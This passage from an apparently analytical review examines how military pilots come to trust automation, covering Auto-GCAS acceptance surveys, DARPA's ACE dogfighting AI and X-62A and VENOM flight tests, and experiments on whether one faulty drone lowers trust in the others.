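| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

These results clearly show a rise, but not its size, because they are verbal descriptions rather than average scores. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by nearly half. If pilots who disliked Auto-GCAS were less likely to answer another questionnaire about it, the rise would look larger than it was. The interviews also indicate a rise, so this probably does not explain the whole change.

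In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS and often confused it with other systems. Early errors added to their uncertainty. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) still concluded from the interviews in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Their account of the first year is somewhat more positive than the one Lyons gave later. Interviews are also limited evidence that the pilots' trust was appropriate, because they show what pilots believe but cannot establish how often the system would work.

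In the surveys, pilots rated four statements about trust on a seven-point scale, including "I can count on Auto-GCAS to work when needed" (Lyons, 2017, *Trust in Automation Research*). Other statements covered the system's performance, how well pilots understood it, how much they benefited from it, whether its designers meant to help them, and whether automated systems in general make mistakes.

In the first year these five factors together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in trust, but only performance and perceived benefits had statistically significant effects of their own. A pilot who rated the system's performance one standard deviation higher than an otherwise similar pilot would trust it about 0.39 standard deviations more. The equivalent figure for perceived benefits was 0.25. In the second year only performance had a significant effect, which rose to 0.53. Lyons suggests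 that pilots had by then become so uniformly positive about the system's benefits and purpose that those ratings could no longer explain differences in trust.

This fits what the test pilots said, but the wording of the questions partly explains the result. One of the performance statements was "Auto-GCAS is reliable", which means nearly the same as saying that one can count on it. A pilot who agreed with one would probably agree with the other, whatever the cause of either belief. Also, only about one pilot in ten had experienced an activation, so most were rating performance they had never seen.

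Another analysis of the 142 first-year responses, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), found that pilots who thought the system was useful also tended to report using it. The link was strong, but both measures came from the same survey.

### How a reputation formed

Even in the third year, about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation, yet trust was nearly universal. Most of them must have based their trust largely on what they had heard, read or watched.

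In May 2016 a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the F-16 headed for the ground. Auto-GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up, then the student regained consciousness and pulled harder. *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from the US aircraft owners' association AOPA, reported that the Air Force later declassified the cockpit video. The video was unusually persuasive. Lyons calls it the tipping point of the second year and says that by the third it had become almost legendary.

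Rumours could also make pilots trust Auto-GCAS too little before they had ever flown with it. Koltai and colleagues had heard gossip that the system had failed to prevent a crash, when the aircraft involved did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with something else. Good performance would not quickly correct such stories, because the system acts so rarely that a pilot may fly for years without an activation that could confirm or refute them.

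A video of a save is good evidence that Auto-GCAS can work, but not of how often it does. A squadron that watched only successes could easily overtrust it. Lyons therefore recommends that organisations introducing a new system share its failures as well as its successes.

Pilots could also try the recovery themselves. By the second year, instructors were telling them to use the pilot-activated version in training, so they learned what it felt like without coming close to a crash. This is a useful test of the manoeuvre, but it doesn't test the harder part, which is whether Auto-GCAS would begin it at the right moment.

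Ho and colleagues found that trust survived the early errors partly because pilots blamed them on hardware. A pilot who thinks a sensor has failed can still trust the software that decides when to pull up and expect a repair to solve the problem, while a pilot who blames the software has reason to doubt it on every flight. The trust preserved by the hardware explanation is calibrated only if that explanation is true. Lyons notes that technical information was important here, so squadrons needed to hear what had gone wrong.

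A new kind of nuisance activation worried pilots in the second year, but trust still rose in the third. By then a fix was on its way, and pilots understood the problem, could predict it and could do something about it. Lyons said in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that his team looked for cases of interference and reported them to the people responsible for the system. The study may therefore have raised the trust it was measuring. That was good for the pilots, but it makes the rise harder to interpret as a natural response to automation.

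Ho and colleagues were surprised to hear from pilots that activations did not damage reputations. According to Lyons, squadrons treated activations as chances to learn. If activations had made pilots look careless, pilots might have hidden them or switched the system off to avoid them.

The study had no comparison group without the videos, the training or the fixes, so it cannot separate their effects. The evidence is strongest for the videos, because many pilots mentioned them and few had any direct experience.

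### What undertrust and overtrust would look like

In the first year, some units flew with Auto-GCAS off altogether. If they did so because they doubted a system that worked, they were undertrusting it and losing its protection. But individual pilots may have been following their unit's policy, in which case the setting reflects their commander's opinion rather than their own.

Others turned it off only for flights where a sudden roll could be dangerous, such as formation flights or battle damage checks, in which one pilot flies close to another's aircraft to inspect it. Turning the system off for those few minutes may have been an example of what Lee and See call specificity.

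A pilot could also leave Auto-GCAS on but avoid triggering it, for instance by pulling out of every practice attack higher than the task requires. Researchers who checked only whether the system was switched on would count this as acceptance. To detect it, they would need to compare heights and pull-up times with the system on and off. They would also have to allow for the chevrons, which are supposed to let pilots recover by themselves before the system acts.

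Leaving Auto-GCAS on is weak evidence that a pilot trusts it. The squadron that trained the student it saved in 2016 had a checklist item for confirming that the system was on, according to Edwards AFB, the California base where much of the testing took place.

The test pilots also worried about overtrust. Three of the 15 said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it. They disagreed about the chevrons for the same reason. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, since other pilots might use them to judge how close to the ground they could get. Those who tested its readiness for operations mostly wanted them on.

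In the surveys, trust had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with statements such as "Auto-GCAS allows me to fly lower to the ground" (0.14 in the first year and 0.18 in the second). This is somewhat reassuring, but pilots might be reluctant to admit to reckless flying. By the third year they were also using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, or firing at targets on the ground. This may be a safe use of good information, but it is close to what the sceptical test pilots had predicted.

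Test pilots expected the "Nintendo" generation to accept the system more readily than older colleagues would. Lyons divided pilots at 500 flight hours and found a statistically significant difference between the two groups. In the published comparison, novices trusted Auto-GCAS about as much as experienced pilots did but showed more potential for complacency. This is a reason to watch the newest pilots most closely, although pilots with more flight hours also tend to be older, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of experience and age.

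### Aircraft saved and aircraft lost

Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and Hobbs and Li gave the same number of pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. Since the F-22 has one seat, the total would be 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

The F-22 figure is disputed, and the system works differently in that aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center counts incidents in 2016, 2020 and 2021 as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure only of the one in Alaska in 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Saves are hard to count partly because each one is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. It is fairly easy to conclude that an aircraft would have crashed if its pilot was unconscious, but a disoriented pilot who was still awake might have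 recovered in time.

A success rate for Auto-GCAS would have to account for its saves, the equipped aircraft that hit the ground with the system on, and the times it acted when it should not have. Two recent F-16 losses are not clear failures of the system. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea, but Taiwan's fleet was still waiting for Auto-GCAS. Taiwan afterwards asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up the work, and new flight software reached testers in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). A US F-16C crashed in South Korea in 2023 after losing part of its electrical power, as Cohen (2024) reports in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*. Auto-GCAS's designers set out to protect working aircraft from their pilots' mistakes, so a power failure falls outside its main purpose.

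Other forces evidently find the record convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is to begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel will fit the system to its F-16s.

### How far the lessons apply to uncrewed aircraft

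Auto-GCAS takes control rarely and for a few seconds, only to save the pilot's life. Almost everything about it favours trust. The pilot wants the same outcome as the designers, and after the recovery she can usually see that the ground was close. The system also responds to a physical fact, whereas a system that inferred that the pilot was overloaded would have a more contentious reason to take control. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that taking control for that reason might surprise her, threaten her professional identity and make her less willing to rely on the system later.

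A pilot directing a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has to trust software with many functions throughout a mission, and often she won't be able to tell afterwards whether it made the best choice. If a drone breaks off an attack, it may have detected a threat she missed, or it may have made a mistake. Engineers could compare Auto-GCAS with decades of crashes into fixed terrain, but nobody has a similar record of CCAs in combat, and an enemy will change tactics to exploit their weaknesses. High trust in Auto-GCAS is therefore not a reason to expect or want high trust in CCAs.

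When AFRL interviewed F-16 and F-22 pilots about a future autonomous wingman, the pilots worried about its reliability, as they had with Auto-GCAS. They also worried about the extra workload and about having no human decision-maker in the other cockpit. Auto-GCAS gave them little reason for the last two worries, since it demands almost no attention and makes only one kind of decision.

The method behind the nuisance budget seems worth copying. CCA designers could measure how often, and at what moments, pilots will tolerate a request or an alert from a drone, and treat that limit as a design requirement. The right figure will not be 1.5 seconds, and it will probably vary with what the pilot is doing. Familiar manoeuvres should also help, at least where the pilot has to fly close to the drone, but requiring them may reduce performance if software finds effective tactics that no pilot would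 recognise.

Reputation will probably matter most in the first years, when many pilots have heard about CCAs but few have flown with one. A single video of a success or a crash could then influence a whole force. Pilots who direct drones every week will soon have far more direct experience of them than F-16 pilots had of Auto-GCAS, which should make them more likely to correct a false reputation. But they will have less justification for blaming a faulty part when the software chose the manoeuvre.

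## Do pilots trust an AI that flies the dogfight?

Auto-GCAS takes the controls for a few seconds to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, whereas the AI in Air Combat Evolution (ACE) flies an entire dogfight while the pilot in the cockpit works on something else. Pilots have let it do this in flight, and researchers have recorded where they looked, how hard they were working and how often they took over. The results suggest that pilots can trust such an AI enough to do other work, but don't yet show that their trust matches how well the AI flies.

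### Dividing the pilot's attention

According to *ACE*, DARPA's summary of the programme, the human plans the engagement and chooses the targets and weapons, while the AI handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. Eventually the same pilot would also direct uncrewed aircraft, each fighting under its own software. In Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who led one of the programme's trust studies, describes the pilot as becoming a "fighter manager" whose life is in the hands of an algorithm.

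This arrangement leaves the pilot with a difficult choice about how closely to watch the AI. Checking its flying takes her attention away from the wider battle, and if she checks constantly, she gains almost nothing from having the AI. But the longer she looks away, the more a mistake can grow before she catches it.

DARPA chose the dogfight because it is fast and violent, and because a pilot who cannot trust software at close range is unlikely to trust it in more complicated fights at long range. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) quotes Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, as saying, "Dogfighting was the problem to solve." Gray wanted a way to start testing AI in the air, and thinks the lessons apply to any task an autonomous system might do.

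The programme's aims include measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting human trust. Increasing trust conflicts with calibrating it when pilots overtrust the AI, because calibration then means reducing their trust. Judging such a programme only by how much trust rose would count overtrust as a success.

### The L-29 flights

Much of the evidence on trust comes from the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which flies two-seat L-29 jet trainers nearly 60 years old. Air Force test pilots flew in them as evaluating pilots. *Automating Flight Control* explains that the AI generated the control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out while the evaluating pilot managed a simulated battle. Cockpit sensors recorded the evaluating pilot's head and eye direction and bodily reactions.

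This compromise exposes the evaluating pilot to real turns and some real danger without giving experimental software control of the aircraft. But it also puts a competent human between the AI and the controls. A safety pilot would presumably refuse a command that was about to cause a collision, and an evaluating pilot who knows this may relax because she trusts her colleague. Low anxiety in an L-29 is therefore weaker evidence of trust in the AI than the same reading would be in an aircraft that the AI controlled.

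Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, asked whether anyone could measure a pilot's trust during a live dogfight. Nine pilots took part in a series of nine combat scenarios. In each, the pilot worked as a mission manager while monitoring an autonomous agent that was flying the pilot's own aircraft against an opponent. The researchers identified three possible signs of trust:

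- how often the pilot disengaged the autonomy
- the cross-check ratio, which reflects how much the pilot looked over to check on it
- the pilot's mental workload, measured in real time.

They compared these signs with conventional questionnaires and concluded that the signs could indicate trust. A pilot who rarely takes over, seldom checks and isn't straining probably trusts the machine. But each sign has other explanations, many of which can arise in a dogfight.

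Disengagement is the most serious of the three because it changes who flies, but it depends as much on the AI's behaviour as on the pilot's attitude. A pilot who takes over because the AI is heading for the ground may still trust it as much as before in level flight.

The cross-check ratio has better support. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted the automation's performance more looked at it less often. It found no such link for trust based on how the automation worked or on why its designers had built it. So how often a pilot checks the AI may indicate whether she expects it to fly well, but not whether she understands it. It may also depend on how busy she is, since a pilot with three urgent messages to answer will check less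 whatever she thinks of the AI.

Workload is the weakest sign of whether pilots trust the AI because, like bodily measures generally, it can change for other reasons. In a master's thesis from Iowa, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to separate some of the causes, including the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the number of tasks in the cockpit. A researcher would have to subtract the effects of all of these before attributing the remaining workload to doubt about the AI.

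Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether that trust is appropriate. Highland and colleagues say that future work still has to sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Gaze alone cannot do this because it does not show how often the AI makes mistakes. Suppose a mistake becomes dangerous four seconds after it first becomes visible. A pilot who glances at the AI every 12 seconds will catch about a third of such mistakes in time, and one who glances every six seconds will catch about two-thirds. If the AI makes one such mistake in 10,000 dogfights, the first pilot may be dividing her attention sensibly. If it makes one in every other dogfight, both pilots are overtrusting it, even though their eye movements have not changed.

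### An aid that redirects attention

A machine might help pilots who find it hard to judge how much to watch the AI. Kyle Smith, a test pilot at Edwards Air Force Base, and Thomas Schnell of the University of Iowa tested this idea in live flight. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) assumes that a pilot has to watch the autonomy enough to stay safe but no more, because the mission needs the rest of her attention.

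Their participants were pilots who flew real air combat manoeuvres. Autonomous agents seemed to control the aircraft, but the autonomy was simulated, as in the earlier L-29 work. During the manoeuvres the pilots carried out other tasks directly related to the fight, both with and without a new "attention calibration system" meant to help them divide their attention between the autonomy and those tasks. The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

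With the system on, the pilots' overall task performance and trust rose, and their workload fell. This is promising because an aid that adds information to a cockpit can easily add work too. In the US Army's computer-task study, automation had not made the work feel easier, perhaps because the aviators kept monitoring it. Smith and Schnell designed their system to ease the burden of monitoring automation, which may be why it reduced workload.

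Higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated. The aid changed where pilots directed their attention without improving the AI's flying. Suppose an agent handles 80 per cent of situations well. If a pilot expected 60 per cent without the aid and 75 per cent with it, the aid made her trust more accurate. If she expected 80 per cent without it and 95 per cent with it, the aid made her overtrust the agent. Trust rises by 15 points in both cases, so comparing average trust scores would not distinguish them.

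However, higher trust might be justified even if the AI flies no better. A pilot whom the system prompts to look at the right moments should catch more errors, so the AI is safer with that pilot than with a distracted one. The pilots may therefore have been right to report higher trust if they were rating the AI and pilot together, but they had less reason to if they were rating only the AI's flying.

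Researchers could test this by having the agent make deliberate mistakes at unpredictable moments and counting how many the pilots catch with and without the aid. Some of these mistakes should come when the aid gives no prompt, because a pilot who has learned to look only when prompted could do very well until the aid misses something. She would then be overtrusting the aid rather than the AI. Better performance on the other tasks cannot rule this out, because a pilot who neglects monitoring has more time for them.

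The research at Edwards has continued alongside this experiment. Kohler reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner to prepare* that the Iowa laboratory sent two L-29s there for thirty days in 2024, partly for Have Fortitude, a Test Pilot School project on trust in autonomy. Smith, then a doctoral student at Iowa, took part. The school's agreement with the laboratory lets its instructors earn doctorates there before they return to teach, so some of the people measuring pilots' trust also train the test pilots who will evaluate these aircraft.

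### Showing the pilot how well the AI is doing

An attention aid can tell a pilot when to look, while other cues can give her a better idea of how the fight is going. SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of ACE's work on measuring trust, designed three such cues. Taylor (2022) presented them at a conference on human systems in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*.

SoarTech tested three cues in virtual reality, using a headset that imitated a fighter pilot's helmet display. The first showed whether the AI judged its position to be offensive, neutral or defensive, and how that was changing. The second estimated the chance of winning, so "W30: 75" meant a 75 per cent chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The third warned of the direction and strength of a turn some seconds before it happened, with a spoken warning if the turn would be especially hard. Pilots had told the designers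 in interviews that they cared about safety, performance and the state of the fight, and each cue covered one of these.

A separate assessor, rather than the AI itself, calculated the win estimate from the AI's past performance in similar situations. This is a sensible precaution, because a neural network that gets a fight wrong may also get its chances of winning wrong. But past performance helps only if the current fight resembles earlier ones, which a competent enemy will try to prevent.

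Pilots found the first cue useful, although some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to calculate, and Taylor concluded that it would be useful only if it was reliable and should probably combine the AI's own assessment with the outside one. The turn warning, which resembles the chevrons in Auto-GCAS, did not fully work during the evaluation. Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight, where a pilot looking down at a screen feels the turn.

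SoarTech also found that the AI reassessed the fight many times a second, too fast for a person to follow, so the display had to smooth out the changes. AIs from different developers did not all supply the same data. This could be a problem for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), because a cue that works with one supplier's software may be unavailable or mean something slightly different with another's.

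A win estimate also needs something to compare it with. Taylor uses a definition from the researchers Okamura and Yamada, who consider three probabilities: the chance that the AI succeeds, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the chance that the pilot would succeed by flying manually. In this scheme:

- overtrust means that the pilot's estimate > her own chance > the AI's actual chance
- undertrust means that the pilot's estimate < her own chance < the AI's actual chance.

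Under this definition, trust is wrong only if it leads to the wrong choice of who should fly. The usual definition is broader and counts any gap between trust and trustworthiness as a fault. The invented cases below show the difference.

| Pilot's own chance | AI's actual chance | Pilot's estimate of the AI | Okamura and Yamada's definition | Usual definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 70% | Overtrust | Overtrust |
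| 60% | 80% | 50% | Undertrust | Undertrust |
| 60% | 80% | 95% | No fault | Overtrust |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | No fault | Undertrust |

The narrower definition works well for deciding whether to take over. A pilot whose own chance is 25 per cent should leave the AI alone when the display reads 40 per cent, even though that reading looks alarming. The definition is less useful for deciding how closely to watch. The pilot in the third row is right to let the AI fly, but she expects it to fail one time in 20 when it will fail one time in five, so she will probably check it too rarely. Since ACE asks pilots to make both decisions, it also needs the usual definition.

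Taylor concludes that a good display must sometimes lead its user to trust the system less. Few suppliers will be eager to build that into their own product, which is another reason to have someone else calculate the estimate.

### The dogfights of 2023

The L-29 experiments measured trust without giving the AI real control, which it did have in the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt to test autonomy. An AI had already beaten an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI software from four developers flew the X-62A in December 2022 against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The team met no major problems, but the aircraft's behaviour differed in some ways from the simulations. The simulator victory alone would therefore have given a pilot incomplete evidence about the aircraft.

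In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The tests lasted about two weeks, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A had a way to disengage the AI that did not depend on the AI itself. According to Kohler's account for the Air Force, they never had to use it during the dogfights.

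The flights required a safety pilot. The Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in flight-critical systems because of the risk and the lack of independent control, and the pilot's disengage switch supplied that control. If the two jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, as seems likely, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, while even an alert pilot needs 2 seconds to begin recovering from a dive. A safety pilot could have stopped an AI that was drifting towards a dangerous position, but probably not one that turned suddenly into its opponent at the closest point.

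The aircraft therefore depended on other protections in those moments. The team wrote safety algorithms for the AI and sometimes revised the flight software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. DARPA said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. This is an achievement for a learned system in one of the most demanding kinds of flying, but the AI, safety limits and careful test planning produced it together. It doesn't show how the AI would have behaved without the limits.

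The record is also short, at 21 test flights. The Air Force reported no disengagements during the dogfights but did not say the same about the rest of the testing. Even if all 21 flights had passed without a disengagement and the software had never changed, the true rate could still have been as high as 13 per cent of flights, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so the evidence about any one version is weaker still.

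Safety pilots disengage an AI when it is about to do something dangerous, not when it is losing, so the unused switch does not show that the AI fought well. Officials said the AI had performed well in general but withheld its wins and losses, citing national security. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at DARPA, argued that asking who won does not capture the nuance of the tests. That is fair if their purpose was to learn how to fly machine learning safely. But a pilot who hands over a dogfight needs the AI to avoid being shot down as well as to avoid collisions, and without the results the public cannot judge whether that trust would be justified.

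The safety pilots' restraint is also fairly weak evidence about trust, because a pilot who trusted the AI too much would have left the switch alone, as would one who correctly judged that it was safe. More importantly, the safety pilot's job is to watch the AI, whereas the pilot in ACE's concept is supposed to focus on other tasks. An AI that is safe under full-time supervision may not be safe with a pilot who glances up every 12 seconds.

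In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A while AI controlled it against a crewed F-16. The jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, and the manoeuvres subjected him to five times the force of gravity. After an hour he said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). By flying, Kendall publicly showed confidence in the AI, but his conclusion went well beyond what the flight tested, which was manoeuvring. Deciding whether to fire also requires identifying the target and judging whether the attack is lawful, and ACE leaves the choice of targets and weapons to a human. In Lee and See's terms, Kendall's trust lacked specificity, since he extended it from manoeuvring to a very different function.

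James Valpiani, then commander of the Test Pilot School, was more cautious. He pointed out that there was no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Without one, each safety pilot has to rely largely on the test team's judgement, which is reasonable for a research aircraft but would not be enough for a squadron.

### From simulated sensors to real ones

The X-62A flights since 2025 have moved closer to combat conditions. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that in a project called Have Remy, flown late that year, the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and the AI evaded it without the pilot's help. Students at the Test Pilot School helped design and test the AI, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). They covered more than 100 test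 points.

Evading a missile is the most like Auto-GCAS of all the things AI has done in the X-62A, and pilots may accept it for the same reasons. But a missile manoeuvres, so a pilot who survives will find it harder to tell whether the AI saved her or the missile would have missed anyway.

Defence Industry Europe reports that the students also gave feedback on algorithms that monitor how closely the flight matches the simulation. These could eventually help pilots calibrate their trust. When an aircraft stops behaving as it did in simulation, its record there becomes a worse guide to what it will do next, so a pilot who knew this as it happened would have good reason to watch more closely. Lockheed's OJ Sanchez describes the wider aim as making people comfortable working alongside AI. That comfort is useful if the AI is reliable, but this kind of monitor would be most valuable when it gave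 pilots reason to be less comfortable.

In April 2026 the X-62A flew 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. This time the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to find and approach a real T-38 jet, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) explains. This matters for trust because a real sensor can lose its target or mistake something else for it. A pilot who sees the AI turn the wrong way now has to work out whether the cause was a bad decision or bad sensor data. Intercepting a single training jet is still much simpler than fighting an opponent who is trying to win.

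A parallel project ran another developer's AI on the aircraft to test updated safety constraints, meant to keep autonomous software within limits set by the operator. These tests may do more for justified trust than the intercepts. If the limits hold whatever the AI does, a pilot doesn't have to predict its every move and can concentrate on whether it is fighting well. The Air Force next plans to give the X-62A a radar, more computing power and better networking to test several sensors and AI agents together.

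There is only one X-62A, which limits how many pilots can fly with its AI. The Air Force and DARPA are therefore modifying ordinary F-16s, nicknamed Vipers, under the Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model (VENOM) project. The project includes six jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). King (2026) reports in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* that the modified aircraft began flying in June 2026 so that pilots could check the new equipment, and that an AI controlled one in flight in July. That was two years after the modifications began, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026).

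The pilot handled the take-off and could take control at any time. DARPA (2026) says a switch moves the aircraft between human and AI control, and that the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. King writes that pilots monitor the AI and make sure each flight meets its test objectives, so for now they are closer to safety pilots than to ACE's battle managers.

That switch also limits what researchers can learn about the CCA from these flights. A pilot who distrusts the AI in an F-16 can take the stick, but a pilot directing a Fury from another cockpit can only send a new directive or call the aircraft off, and software will still do the flying. She also will not feel the aircraft's turns. How often pilots disengage the AI in VENOM may therefore be a poor guide to how often they would step in with a CCA, although their reasons for doubting it could well be similar.

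VENOM's aircraft will next serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), which aims to test several AI agents in long-range combat and prepare pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Valpiani, who helped to run AIR until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy combat AI would be in war. Highland, whose 2022 study left open whether its nine pilots trusted the AI too much, too little or about right, succeeded him as programme manager. Highland now has access to a fleet that the AI actually flies, with a pilot who can take over if it fails. Researchers could introduce harmless faults into the AI's flying while the pilot manages a battle, and measure how long she takes to notice them.

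## How do pilots judge several drones at once when one of them fails?

The pilot in the X-62A judges one AI, but a pilot directing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) may have to judge four or more and, when one fails, decide how far to trust the rest. In experiments with students and other civilians, people have repeatedly lost trust in working machines because another one was faulty. AFRL found no such effect in fighter pilots, although it tested only 13 and made sure they knew when a drone had failed.

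### The pull-down effect

An operator with several machines can judge each on its own record, which researchers call component-specific trust, or form one opinion of the whole set, which they call system-wide trust. *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) tested which kind of trust people form. During a simulated drone flight, 36 participants worked on a tracking task while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid that had its own level of reliability. The participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into a single estimate, so the worse aid lowered their trust in the better one. *Trustworthy UAV relationships* credits Keller and Rice with the term "pull-down effect".

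A pilot who judges several drones by their combined record can trust the reliable ones too little and the unreliable one too much. Suppose three drones identify targets correctly 98 per cent of the time and a fourth only 60 per cent. If the pilot expects the average, 88.5 per cent, from all four, she will underestimate the three good drones by 9.5 points and overestimate the bad one by 28.5. She may waste time double-checking the good drones, but relying on the fourth could lead her to attack the wrong target.

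With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system, so a low opinion of the whole system was fairly accurate. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the effect persisted in later experiments with one unreliable gauge in four and one in eight. The four-gauge experiment also dropped the second task, so a heavy workload can't fully explain the effect. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms had a stronger effect than missed problems.

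Rice and colleagues then ran two online surveys. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a commercial flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people had less trust in the masks, and also in unrelated equipment such as the autopilot and the landing gear. The same thing happened when 120 others imagined driving a rental car and some read that its low-fuel light had come on with the tank almost full. The only predictor of who would lose trust in the equipment that still worked was how negatively people said they felt when automation fails, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Age, income and experience with automation did not predict it.

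These reactions may be reasonable. The researchers in the gauge experiments knew that the other aids were reliable because they had programmed them. A passenger cannot be sure that the rest of the plane is sound, since an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear.

This matters for CCAs because several drones may run the same software. Suppose a pilot expects each drone to make an error on 2 per cent of its tasks, and then one makes a serious error. If a damaged sensor caused it, she should still expect a 2 per cent error rate from the others, but if the cause is a software defect they all share, she should perhaps expect 20 per cent. If she thinks the two causes are equally likely, her best estimate for the other drones is 11 per cent, and she is right to trust them less until she learns more. An experimenter who knew that a sensor was the cause would record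 her lower trust in the other drones as a pull-down effect.

Tyler Shaw of George Mason University ran an experiment for the Air Force that was closer to a CCA pilot's work. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes how 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves to targets. Software labelled each target as friendly or enemy. The students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before responding, or accept the label without looking. For some students every drone was always right, while for others one of the four was right only 70 per cent of the time. Some knew each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response.

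Students who had a faulty drone but none of this information trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Those who had the information matched their trust to each drone's reliability better, but performed little better. Shaw interprets the equal ratings as system-wide trust. A simpler explanation is that many students never worked out which drone was faulty, since anyone who accepted a label without looking could not have known it was wrong. Equal ratings alone are therefore weak evidence of a pull-down effect. A better test is whether students trusted the three good drones less than other students did when all four were good.

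In an online study, AFRL researchers and their colleagues found a related effect in swarms, whose members coordinate with their nearest neighbours. People were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its members degraded, even after controlling for how well it found targets (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*). However, an operator usually relies on a swarm as a unit, so she has little use for a separate opinion of each member, whereas a CCA pilot may have to choose which drone to send.

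### The test with fighter pilots

Rice and colleagues had asked whether trained pilots would show the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons of AFRL and four colleagues tested this in a cockpit simulator and published the results in 2024 as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* The 13 participants were active and retired fighter pilots with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, according to Dolan's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024).

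Each pilot flew six missions with four CCAs, and in four of those missions one drone made an error. The pilots had to watch for unusual behaviour, report it, and finally choose one drone to strike a target on the ground. Slides made while the study was under way, Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, show that the error was mild, with the drone lagging behind in formation and then correcting itself. If a pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each mission, the pilots rated their trust and how mentally demanding it had been to work with a drone.

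Over the six missions, each pilot saw a faulty drone four times, a sound drone alongside a faulty one 12 times, and a sound drone in a fault-free mission eight times. If a faulty drone pulled down trust in the others, pilots would have trusted the sound drones less in those 12 cases than in the eight fault-free ones. Lyons's team found no significant drop. The pilots distinguished the unreliable drone from the others, as component-specific trust predicts.

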